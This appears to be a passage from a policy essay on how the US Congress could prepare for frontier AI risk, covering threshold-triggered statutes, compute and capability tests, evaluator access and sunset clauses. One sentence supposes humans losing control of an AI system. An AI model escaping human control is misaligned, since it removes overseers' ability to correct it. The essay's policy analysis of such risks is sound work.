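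The argument for waiting is that nobody knows which rules will be useful. *Radical Optionality* describes the libertarian position of Adam Thierer, who would have governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. The paper acknowledges that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies without doing more harm than good. The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 support that caution, since the danger looked smaller as scientists tested it. The argument's strength depends on being able to correct mistakes later, which was possible with laboratory rules but may not be possible once humans lose control of an AI system.

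### Laws that Congress could pass in advance

To prepare for an event that may leave little time to legislate, Khan and colleagues recommend statutes that take effect automatically when AI crosses a specified threshold of risk. Until then, developers would have few obligations, so fewer of them would have a strong reason to oppose such a bill. Members who think the danger is remote would also have little reason to vote against it.

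Congress has passed laws with automatic consequences before. The 2011 law that created the joint committee on deficit reduction also required spending cuts if the committee failed. The cuts took effect in 2013, but later Congresses loosened them several times. An automatic rule can therefore take effect even when Congress is deadlocked, but a majority that wants to undo it still can.

Defining the threshold is harder. California's frontier law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That figure is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. A test of dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, though developers could dispute its results and it might miss a new kind of danger. The 2004 smallpox provision defined the virus too broadly, which illustrates the risk of drafting too early.

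Someone also has to decide that a model has crossed a legal threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and on November 10 the company said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build. The announcement created no federal duty. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had published an assessment of the same acceleration. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers move faster. A law with a threshold would need to let a regulator see such evidence even when the public could not.

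If the power depended on a formal finding by the president, a president who called the danger a hoax could decline to make one. An independent testing office could make the finding instead, or the law could apply whenever a developer's own tests exceeded a set score. Officials would find it harder to block a law triggered by a score, but developers would have a reason to choose tests that produce low scores. Requiring outside evaluators to run the tests would reduce that problem.

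The 1938 drug law shows how useful it can be to have a finished bill ready. Sponsors of the competing frontier AI drafts could agree now on the responsible agency, the lead committee and the first few emergency powers, and leave the rest for later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists related research questions, including what emergency plan the US government should have and how to stage safe demonstrations that would convince officials of a danger.

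Some preparation takes years, so it has to be done before any event. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no final rule in force in November 2026. An emergency statute that relied on a new office, new tests and new rules could face the same delay, so Congress would have to fund the testers before it needed them.

Khan and colleagues also suggest sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. An expiry date can win over members who fear a bad rule will become permanent, and it forces lawmakers to revisit a fast-moving subject. Experience with sunsets is mixed. Congress gave 16 Patriot Act powers an end date of 2005, then made most of them permanent, but it let the cybersecurity information-sharing law lapse twice. For frontier AI, an expiry date on the detailed testing rules would be less risky than one on the whole law, because developers'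 basic duty to report dangerous incidents would stay in force while Congress argued about the rest.
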